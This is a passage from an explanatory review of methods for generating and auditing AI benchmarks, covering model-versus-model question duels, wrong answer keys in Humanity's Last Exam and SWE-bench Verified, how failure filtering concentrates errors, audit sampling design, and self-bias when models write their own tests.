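The questions separate the four strong models from the four weak ones very well but hardly separate the strong models from one another. The sample questions are mostly textbook exercises. GPT-5.2's, for instance, is about Arnold's cat map, a standard example in courses on dynamical systems. Specialists understand this mathematics, so the results can be compared with human judgement, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on mathematics beyond human comprehension.

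To see whether the ratings measure ability, the team compared them with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions written by people, AIME, BRUMO and HMMT. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85. Most of this agreement comes from the ratings and the competitions splitting the models into the same two groups. In the competitions, the strong four scored above 80% and the weak four below 28%. A ranking that put the strong group first and ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

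The team also estimated the ratings from part of the data and used them to predict the remaining results. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting that the solver would win. Much of this improvement again comes from the gap between the strong and weak models. Judging by the scores in the table, predicting that every strong model succeeds and every weak one fails would be right about 82% of the time. The remaining ten percentage points suggest that the ratings also capture real differences between authors and among the weak models.

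### How much human work remained

The models that wrote the questions challenged 618 answers, 593 of them successfully. Most challenges didn't go to a person because the judge models agreed. Human adjudicators ruled on 44 disputes about answers and 17 about questions or their authors' solutions. Including preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at writing questions, they made 186 rulings. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models.

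The human work took about 90 hours, and the model fees were about $3,300. If the 90 hours cover all 186 rulings, each ruling took 29 minutes on average, including second opinions on doubtful cases. Experts needed about 24 minutes to check each of FLAME's textbook problems. Ruling on a single alleged error was evidently no quicker than checking a whole problem, so the method saves labour by sending few disputes to people.

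Marro and colleagues also tried replacing the human adjudicators with each of the eight models. Even the weak models usually agreed with the human rulings, and the rankings either stayed the same or had one pair of neighbours swapped (a rank correlation of 0.98). The agreement on individual rulings is encouraging, but the stable rankings are weak evidence that models can replace human adjudicators, because people had directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 contests and changing the adjudicator could hardly have changed the order.

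### Errors that nobody finds

The main objection to this method is that a wrong answer can survive because every judge misses the same error. Suppose six judges each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it in one case in a million. If they always miss the same errors, all six will miss it in one case in ten. A unanimous verdict is therefore strong evidence only if the judges make different mistakes.

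Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

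Results in law are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These figures are only indirect evidence about critics. A multiple-choice question has few wrong options, and one of them may be especially tempting. Checking a specific alleged error is also easier than answering a question, but a critic with the same misconception as the solver won't raise the error in the first place.

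Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing unrefuted answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.23%. Most involved weak models. For example, nine of the 62 unrefuted answers from GPT-3.5 contradicted GPT-5.2's, which suggests that about one in seven was a missed error. Only three of the 1,570 pairs of answers from the four strong models contained a contradiction.

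The team infers from this that critics will miss fewer errors as models improve. Strong models probably answer nearly all of these fairly easy questions correctly, which would explain the low rate among them. But two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the test can't detect a shared blind spot. GPT-5.4, which compared the answers, may have the same blind spot.

A second check compared the models' critiques with GPT-5.4's opinion. Agreement ranged from 88% to 96%, and even GPT-3.5 reached 95%. Marro and colleagues conclude that finding errors is much easier than avoiding them. They also report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed errors in one number. For all eight models, these scores match what one would get if the critic and GPT-5.4 never agreed that an answer was correct. If the sample contained no such cases, the agreement rates mainly measure how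 often an alleged error was real and give little information about how many errors the critics missed.

More broadly, the paper replies that it openly defines correctness relative to the critics and the time available. Testers can run stronger critics on the old questions and update the ratings without writing new questions. The paper also points out that ordinary benchmarks rely on imperfect measures, and the errors in FrontierMath's hand-written answer keys support this. But new critics will help only if they can find what the old ones missed. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they can, since better models made more similar errors.

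### Letting solvers overrule the author

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps an answer key but lets solvers overturn it. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the others'. If any solver disagreed with the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 read the competing solutions, decided whether the problem had a unique answer, and selected one. GPT-5.4 removed 11 of the 570 problems.

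Kimi K2.5 wrote one problem about counting the subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11, and gave 199 as the answer. If the numbers are seats in order around a table, any two chosen seats must be at least three places apart. There are 19 valid choices that include seat 1, 19 that include seat 2, and 60 that include neither, for a total of 98. Most of the solvers found this answer, and GPT-5.4 corrected the answer key.

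This procedure works when an author makes a careless slip and the solvers don't. If the solvers share a misconception, the procedure could replace a correct answer with their wrong one. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which selected the same answer 99.4% of the time. On the two problems where the models differed, each model was wrong once. This suggests that random mistakes are rare, but the models could still share mistakes. The procedure also skips any problem on which every solver agrees with the author, which happened with about 39% of them.

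### Puzzles that code can check

If a program can check an answer, nobody needs to look for errors in it. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) has models challenge each other with programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that takes an input and returns true or false, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. For example, a function might take two whole numbers *u* and *v* and return true only if *u*² − 61*v*² = 1 and *v* is greater than 10^17. The code contains this condition but no method for meeting it.

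In a duel, two models take turns as author and solver for 14 rounds. The author supplies a puzzle and a private solution, and the program runs the solution first. If the solution fails, the solver gets a point. If it works, the solver attempts the puzzle. A correct answer makes the round a draw, and a wrong one gives the author a point. Both models see the earlier puzzles and results, so an author can adjust to its opponent.

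Eighteen models played 918 duels, for a total of 12,852 puzzles. The model fees were about $2,350, or 18 cents per puzzle, and no person wrote or marked anything. Henniger and Poesia converted the results into Elo ratings, which use the same logistic formula as above on a different scale. Their rank correlation was 0.69 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.77 with scores on GPQA Diamond. The ratings were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings from the tournament's three repetitions.

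Models that wrote a puzzle won only 16% of their rounds. The opponent solved the puzzle in 56% of rounds, and the author's own solution was wrong in 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the right theory for its puzzle about *u*² − 61*v*², but made a mistake multiplying large numbers. GPT-5.4 was the most successful author, winning 60% of its rounds, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38%.

Solving a puzzle earns only a draw, so a model can gain points only when its own puzzle defeats the opponent or the opponent's solution fails. As a result, the Elo ranking is almost the same as a ranking by success at writing puzzles. With its reasoning effort set low, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best rate, but finished fourteenth because two-thirds of its own puzzles came with wrong solutions. The solving rates are a better measure of which model answers questions best.

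The puzzles became harder during the duels. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last. Three other models, which attempted the puzzles outside the duels, also did worse on the later ones.

Much of the difficulty comes from problems that are easier to set than to solve. One GPT-5.4 puzzle requires finding a factor of a large number, with the prime 2^127 − 1 as the intended answer. A setter can construct such a number by multiplication, but the solver has to factor it. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involve hashing, which scrambles an input so that it is hard to recover. For 99 of its 670 valid puzzles, neither the opponent nor GPT-5.4 itself, working without its notes, could find a solution. Henniger and Poesia rightly regard such puzzles as difficult, but failing to reverse a hash by hand is poor evidence about expert reasoning.

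Checking by code rules out a wrong answer key, but it doesn't ensure that the puzzle tests what its author intended. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle that was supposed to require a theorem about remainders, and GPT-5.5 solved it by entering 1. Another puzzle was based on the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, and Claude Opus 4.7 remembered the answer instead of searching through about four billion possibilities.

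*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to tell whether a task is difficult or broken. Nine models wrote tasks in the form of small interactive programs, which other models had to win within 24 actions. The model that wrote a task also wrote a hint for it, and solvers played the task with and without the hint. If a solver wins only with the hint, the task can't be impossible, and the hint shows roughly what the solver was missing.

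At first, most tasks were easy, and solvers won 84.9% of games without a hint. The models that wrote the tasks then saw how the others had played and revised their programs once, after which solvers won 78.5% without a hint. The average benefit from the hints rose from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points, so the revision made the tasks harder, but hints could offset part of the added difficulty. The best solvers were not the best task writers here, whereas in the Token Games models that were good at one were mostly good at the other.

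### Fields where one error can't settle the matter

Marro and colleagues expect their method to work in mathematics, programming and some related subjects, such as algorithm design. They exclude subjective judgements and name ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis as fields where the method may not apply. For example, an economist can point to an arithmetic error in a policy paper, but no single line proves that the paper gives too little weight to a risk, and another competent economist may weigh that risk differently.

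Even in mathematics, some false claims have no short refutation. If a model claims that an object with certain properties exists but doesn't construct it, a critic may have to prove that no such object exists. The critic can use an obscurity critique to reject the answer for lack of justification, but that doesn't show the claim is false.

Many professional questions involve both checkable facts and judgment. Anyone can look up whether a legal answer relies on a repealed statute or a prescription is for ten times the maximum dose. But which argument a court would find stronger, or whether a patient with several illnesses should have surgery, usually depends on the whole case. In these fields a critic can catch factual errors, but specialists still have to judge the conclusion.

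## Wrong answer keys, and why selecting hard questions multiplies them

Specialists make mistakes too. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, because Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 of its public questions in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 as originally published, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

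Many items come with a rationale, the author's written solution. The 1,143 include any item whose only fault is in its rationale, even though such a fault doesn't affect any model's score. The share of items with wrong answers may therefore be less than three-quarters.

### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several frontier models also attempted each question repeatedly, and software compared their answers with the key. In-house reviewers weighed the specialists' judgments and the models' results, and confirmed an item only if they found nothing wrong with its question or answer. They could recheck an item that strong models kept failing, but they didn't accept agreement among models as proof that a key was right.

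The second stage covered items that looked repairable in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where specialists can usually establish the right answer. Two independent teams proposed corrections that kept each item's original purpose, and language models proposed others. In-house specialists then chose among the proposals or combined them, and put any item they couldn't settle in the uncertain group. In physics, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences, the team marked the answer as uncertain for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the items it hadn't confirmed, so for those subjects the audit mostly shows how hard the keys are to check.

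The team sorted the faults into 19 types. Five concern the question: ambiguous or contradictory wording, a false factual premise, missing information, a conflict with accepted theory, and notation errors that obscure the meaning. Four concern the answer, which can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, or garbled. The other ten concern the rationale and include circular arguments, steps that contradict each other, and theorems applied outside their scope. The share of faulty answers that were wrong, rather than incomplete, vague, or garbled, ranged from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In computer science, 95% of the faults in questions were notation errors.

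One mathematics item asked for the dimension of a space in terms of a whole number *n*. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 1, 3 and 6 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The original key gave a different formula, and working out small cases was enough to show it was wrong.

A computer science item is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes words and a large target model accepts or rejects them. The target accepts a word with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability that the target gives the word and *q* is the draft's. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original key was a rate below 1, because graphics processors use slightly different calculations for the two roles. In theory *p* equals *q*, so the rate is exactly 1, and the team changed the key to that. An engineer could defend the original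 answer as a description of real hardware, so the item may have been ambiguous rather than wrong.

Correcting the benchmark raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the items whose question or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%.

Only the changed items can move the total score, so their share of the test is roughly the overall gain divided by the gain on those items. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. Four of the other six models in the results table also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only items needed a change to the question or answer, not counting any faults among the items that the team left uncertain.

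The rise in scores doesn't independently prove that the new keys are right. The models that proposed repairs had access to earlier model answers, and changing a key to match those answers would raise scores even if the change were a mistake. But specialists made the final decisions, and the models still failed about half of the repaired items, so the team can't simply have adopted the models' answers.

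An earlier audit, by FutureHouse, focused on chemistry and biology. In 2025, the company, which builds AI systems for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the answer keys against published literature. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

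Phan and colleagues responded with their own check, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on what counts as an error. The original reviewers had been free to skip any rationale that would take more than five minutes to verify.

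### How a filter turns 5% into 34%

Failure filtering could account for many of these errors. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong keys. The models used as a filter answer 90% of the 950 sound items correctly, so they fail 95 of them. They also fail the 50 items with wrong keys, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The filter keeps the 145 failed items, which raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to 34%.

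More generally, let *e* be the share of items with wrong keys and *a* the share of sound items that the models answer correctly. After filtering,

share of wrong keys = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

| Wrong keys before filtering | *a* = 50% | *a* = 90% | *a* = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |

The effect gets worse as models improve. A generator with a 5% error rate might be good enough for testing models that solve half of its sound questions. If the models solve 98% of them, nearly three-quarters of the questions selected as hard will have wrong keys. Selecting only questions that several models fail also raises the share of wrong keys. If five models each solve half of the sound questions and their failures are independent, all five fail only one sound question in 32, and the error rate rises from 5% to 63% among the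 selected questions. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the increase would be smaller.

The denominator in the formula is the share of all items that pass the filter, so filtering multiplies the error rate by one over that share. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model check, or 19%, which gives a factor of 5.4. An error rate of 3.3% among the attempts would therefore produce the 18% that Phan and colleagues found in biology, chemistry and health. This calculation is rough, because human reviewers later removed some bad items and the pass rate may differ between subjects. But it shows how a fairly careful group of writers could produce a benchmark with many errors.

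The formula assumes that models always miss an item with a wrong key. This isn't quite true. On the items in Humanity's Last Exam that later needed repair, models matched the original key between 8% and 20% of the time, sometimes perhaps because the fault didn't change the answer. If models match a wrong key with probability *b*, the formula becomes

share of wrong keys = *e*(1 − *b*) / (*e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

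With *b* = 15%, the 34% in the example falls to 31%. The correction is larger when the solver resembles the generator and makes the same mistakes. With *b* = 50%, the share falls to 21%, because the filter throws out many of the questions with wrong keys as too easy.

FLAME, the benchmark generated from textbooks, may be an example. Its expert audit of 202 problems found about 1.5% of the keys wrong. Judging by their scores, Gemini or Claude disagreed with the key on roughly a tenth of the problems. If both models always disagreed with wrong keys, about 15% of these disagreements should have come from errors in the key, but the experts found only two such errors in 88 disagreements. The true error rate may be lower than 1.5%, since the audit sample was too small to rule this out. But the same two models had written and checked the questions, so they may also have repeated some of the key's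 mistakes when answering.

According to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic language models, wrong keys limit scores on the ArabicMMLU benchmark to about 96%. In the filtered set with 34% wrong keys, the limit would be 66%, and an observer could easily think a model with that score still lacks ability.

One remedy is to keep a question only if at least one strong model's answer matches the key, as Autodata's acceptance rule in effect does. This removes most questions with wrong keys, which tend to have low discrimination, but also any question that is too hard for all the models.

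### Where the errors collect

OpenAI found this pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A model must fix a fault in existing software, and tests serve as the answer key. Engineers had chosen the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

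About 82 of the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with were faulty, which is 16% of the full set even if all the other tasks are sound. The error rate among those 138 tasks was therefore up to 3.6 times the overall rate. If they had been used as a "hard" version of the benchmark, most of its tasks would have been faulty.

Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath don't show the same pattern. It repaired or deleted 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). This makes sense if the tiers reflect how advanced the mathematics is rather than which problems models failed, because a wrong key makes a problem look harder without making its mathematics more advanced.

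EternalMath's tiers depend on how many models solve an item, so wrong answer keys should be concentrated in the Hard tier. The 98% match in the audit by Ma and colleagues is consistent with an overall error rate of up to about 7%. If the rate is 7% and all the errors are in the Hard tier, which holds 52% of the items, about 14% of that tier's keys are wrong (0.07/0.52 = 0.135).

This estimate is pessimistic, and at the observed error rate of 2%, the figure would be 4%. But GPT-5.1 scored only 6.9% on the Hard tier, so in the worst case the tier has about twice as many wrong keys as items that GPT-5.1 got right. A 98% match across the whole benchmark therefore doesn't establish that the keys are reliable enough for someone who wants to use only the hardest items.

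### Five ways to check a key

**Executing code** removes arithmetic mistakes and can expose a wrong formula if someone also tests small cases directly, but it doesn't help if the program receives the wrong inputs. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc, a benchmark whose questions ask for a medical calculation based on a patient's record. Some answer keys were wrong because the value taken from the record was wrong, and others because the logic for combining values was wrong. Other questions had no possible answer, and the paper suggests changing their keys to "not available". Physicians agreed with the error findings in all seven of their reviews, but a sample that small is compatible with an agreement rate as low as 59%.

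Code that tests a submitted solution can also check for the wrong thing. In 35.5% of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required particular implementation details. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A verifier can also be too lenient. Suppose a question asks for a list of ten different whole numbers, no two of which add up to another number on the list. If the verifier doesn't check that the numbers are different, the number 1 repeated ten times will pass. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, human reviewers check that the code covers every essential condition, rejects plausible but invalid answers, and accepts valid answers other than the stored one.

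A formal proof gives stronger protection. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, even if many models share a misconception about it. But a person or model still has to translate the question into formal language. For example, "only members may vote" means that anyone who may vote is a member. If a model instead translates it as "every member may vote", the checker will accept any valid proof from that false assumption.

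Such mistakes are common. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked from each of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Correcting the errors raised the accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

Checking whether models agree takes little effort and can point to errors where nobody thought to look. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly by hand, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One question asked which sampling methods three descriptions referred to, and its key listed the methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or required results from an earlier question that the models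 hadn't seen.

This method finds a wrong key only if almost all the models disagree with it. If two or more share the key's mistake, the question isn't flagged. Models that share a mistake can also outvote a correct key, which is the risk in MathDuels. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and the models agree on the right answer for 80% of those items, but they also agree on the same wrong answer for 2% of the items with correct keys. A key that the models unanimously contradict would then be wrong 68% of the time. If shared mistakes affected 10% of the items with correct keys instead of 2%, this would fall to 30%, and replacing keys with the majority answer would add more errors than it fixed. Shared mistakes are most likely on hard questions.

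The number of errors a model flags also depends on how strict it is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a dataset in which people had marked the better of two replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 of the labels as wrong. At least two of three models from different companies agreed on 118 errors, and all three on only 38. Preferences are more subjective than answers to science questions, so models may disagree less about an ordinary answer key.

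A more refined method is based on which models miss an item, not just how many. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use a statistical model to estimate each language model's ability and each item's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others, so it is an efficient way to decide what a person should check first. Models' stated confidence may also help find bad items. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, which is probably too little to identify individual bad items reliably.

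Checking an answer against its source can catch a mistake that every model makes, because the source is independent of the models. For example, if they all wrongly classify a drug as safe for patients with kidney disease, checking the clinical guideline would reveal the error. But a model doing the checking may misread the passage in the same way as the model that wrote the question. The source can also be wrong, outdated or in conflict with other literature.

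An answer based on a correct source can still be wrong if the question changes the conditions. One item in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the cost of combining two database tables without storing intermediate results. The question writer's solution reduced the size of the tables as if the system had stored filtered copies, which the question ruled out. Comparing each step with a textbook might not reveal the error, because the method itself doesn't apply to this question.

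In **expert re-derivation**, a specialist answers the question independently and then compares the result with the key. It is the only one of these methods that tests the whole item, including whether the question is clear. It is also slow, and experts make mistakes. Before the AI-assisted audit of FrontierMath, human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog. The check is also less independent if the specialist asks a language model for help, since the model may share the generator's misconception.

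An expert who sees the author's solution may check the problem the author intended rather than the one written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction to a public problem whose statement contained an error. Several models had correctly answered the question as written rather than the one its author intended.

### Designing an audit

The cheap methods are useful for finding errors to repair, but they don't give the error rate of a benchmark. The 59.4% in OpenAI's audit applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and the 81% in Land and Bikel's study applies only to flagged items. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample, and because wrong keys collect among the items that models fail, the sample should be divided by difficulty:

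1. Sort the items into tiers by how often models solve them, with a separate tier for items that no model solves.
2. Draw a random sample from each tier, with extra items from the hardest ones.
3. Give an expert the question without the key, the rationale or any model's answer. The expert writes down an answer and notes any ambiguity or missing information, without using a language model.
4. If the expert's answer differs from the key, show both answers to a second expert, in random order and without saying which is the key. The second expert can accept one, both or neither.
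5. Count wrong keys, ill-posed questions and unsettled cases separately.
6. Report the error rate for each tier with a confidence interval, and weight the tiers by size to get the overall rate.

Suppose a benchmark has 600 items that at least one model solves and 400 that none does. Experts check 60 of the first group and find one wrong key, then check 100 of the second and find eight. The error rates are 1.7% and 8%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0% to 9% and 4% to 15%. The overall estimate is 0.6 × 1.7% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.2%. Dividing the nine errors by the 160 checked items would give 5.6%, which is too high because unsolved items make up a larger share of the sample than of the benchmark.

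Reports should give the error rate as a range when experts can't settle some cases. If the experts found eight wrong keys among the 100 hard items and couldn't decide on another five, between 8% and 13% of the keys in that sample are wrong. Leaving out the undecided items would make the benchmark look more reliable than it is, since the hardest items to check are probably more likely than average to have wrong keys.

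Showing that the error rate is low takes a fairly large sample, even when the check finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* items is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 60 items therefore rules out a rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 items. Experts spent 24 minutes per problem on FLAME's textbook questions. At that pace, checking 300 items takes 120 hours for each tier, not counting second opinions. Research-level questions would take longer.

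## Measuring the quality and the bias of a generated benchmark

A benchmark whose answer key is entirely correct can still be a poor test if its questions don't separate good models from bad ones, or if they favour the model that wrote them. Researchers look for both faults in a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

### Discrimination and rank agreement

To calculate an item's discrimination, a researcher takes each model's result on that item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and its score on all the other items, and finds the correlation between the two. The item has to stay out of the score, because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. In this example, five models have taken a test, and a researcher is considering three more items:

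| Model | Score on the other items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | right | wrong |
| B | 80% | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | 70% | right | right | right |
| D | 60% | wrong | wrong | right |
| E | 50% | wrong | right | right |

Two of the five models fail each item, so all three items are equally difficult. The models' scores differ from their average of 70% by 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 points. For item 1, the differences for the three models that answered correctly add up to 30. The sum of squared differences from the average is 1,000 for the scores and 1.2 for the item's ones and zeros, so the discrimination is 30/√(1,000 × 1.2) = 0.87. For item 2, the differences cancel out, so its discrimination is 0. Item 3 has a discrimination of −0.87. A negative value can be a sign of a wrong answer key, since strong models then lose the point when they give the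 right answer.

The discrimination of a single item is very uncertain when few models attempt it. If ten models attempt an item unrelated to ability, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.33. The average discrimination over hundreds of items is more useful.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both tests place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If an older test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a generated one ranks them A, C, B, D, E, the tests disagree only on the order of B and C. Nine of the ten pairs match, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rank correlation, another common measure, gives 0.9 for the same two rankings, so a tau value should not be compared directly with a Spearman value.

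As in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, much of the agreement can come from the gap between strong and weak models. A test that reliably places A, B and C above D and E but orders each group at random has an average tau of 0.6.

### Comparing language models as question writers

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare language models as generators. They began with four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and the understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions. From each one, their software extracted a "domain card" that lists topics, subtopics, typical terms, and any requirements about language or images. The cards also contain sample questions, and the generator's prompt template includes excerpts from them, so a generated test may imitate the original's style as well as its subject. Counting Chinese and English versions,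 and versions with and without images, there were nine sets of questions to write.

Six generators each wrote about 300 questions for every set, with two more generators added for computer science in English. Quotas fixed the mix of topics, formats and five difficulty levels. They also required some adversarial questions, which target mistakes that models are likely to make. When a batch fell short of a quota, the software requested more questions of the missing kind.

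Ten models then answered the questions (twelve for computer science in English). Software marked about 78% of the answers by comparing them with the answer key, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the rest. Another LLM judge looked for ambiguous questions and wrong keys. Of the 16,669 items, 14,893 passed the filters, leaving about 152,000 marked answers.

The share of items removed by the filters rose steadily from 4% at the lowest requested difficulty to 20% at the highest. The filters also removed 19% of the adversarial items, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones. Asking for harder questions evidently produces more faulty ones, even before failure filtering raises their share further.

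The generators differed widely:

| Generator | Items removed | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

GPT-5 mini was the best on both measures overall, but the ranking changed with the subject. Qwen3-Next, last in this table, wrote the most discriminating questions for computer science in Chinese. A benchmark maker should therefore try several generators on the subject they want to test.

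The correlation between the two columns is −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are ambiguous or invalid, and that this noise weakens discrimination. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across only six generators is weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.38, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation is only −0.15. For computer science in English, with eight generators, the correlation is 0.04.

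The share of removed items includes more than errors, because the filters also dropped items they couldn't score. They removed 24% of questions that required a structured answer, such as a table, and 6% of ordinary multiple-choice questions. A generator that wrote more structured questions would therefore look worse.

Two people checked 150 of the items, and both finished rating 146 of them. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of these (3.4%), but both found one in only one item. The 3.4% rate is well below the 10.7% that the filters removed, but the raters agreed so little about which items were faulty that their estimate is a weak check on the filters.

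Models' skill at answering questions correlated only weakly with their skill at writing them (Spearman correlation of 0.37). Zheng and colleagues treat question writing as a separate ability. This correlation can't settle whether they are right, because it covers only six models, and random orderings would produce one at least as high about a quarter of the time. *Environment Duels* supports their view, but *The Token Games* doesn't, since its best solvers were mostly also its best puzzle writers.

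### Why models do well on their own questions

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark that it generated. To measure this self-bias, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models.

They then compare the result with a benchmark written by people:

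self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a human-written test on which the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.2. On the test it generated, it scores 78% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.3. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.1, which is equivalent to six percentage points on its own test.

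Dividing by the average adjusts only roughly for differences in difficulty, so an easy generated test can hide a strong model's self-bias. A model that scores 75% when the others average 50% has a relative score of 1.5. If the others average 80% on the model's own test, even a perfect score gives it only 1.25. The formula then gives a self-bias of −0.25 or lower, whether or not the questions favour the model.

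Yuan's team, which also developed BenchMaker, used that method to generate tests with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics (relative to MATH) and 0.058 in language understanding (relative to MMLU-Pro). Some models had a negative bias on generated tests. The team attributes this to contamination, which would inflate those models' scores on the human-written benchmarks.

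The team also ran separate experiments to isolate three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Effect in mathematics | Effect in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The model writes the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | o3-mini rewords and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

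Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In both subjects, that sum is larger than the measured self-bias, so the effects probably overlap.

A wrong answer key helps the model that wrote it because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 10% of a test's keys are wrong, and the generator and a rival model both answer 80% of the other items correctly. On the items with wrong keys, the generator repeats its own mistake 60% of the time, and the rival makes the same mistake 10% of the time. The generator scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%, and the rival scores 73%, although they are equally capable.

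Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies, all of which use several generators:

- The generators pool their ideas for topics, and each writes questions from a merged list.
- A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- The author of a question reviews the other generators' answers and reasoning before it settles on a key.
- The final test combines questions from all the generators. It takes more questions from a generator if the scores on that generator's test correlate closely with the combined scores, and a program recalculates these weights until they stop changing.

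In mathematics, the first three remedies together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining tests from several generators lowered it to 0.022, and the weights lowered it further, to 0.014. Most of the improvement probably comes from dilution. With three generators, each writes about a third of the questions, and a third of 0.100 is 0.033, close to the 0.031 that the team measured for an equal mixture. Each model still has an advantage on its own questions, which models that wrote none of the questions lack.

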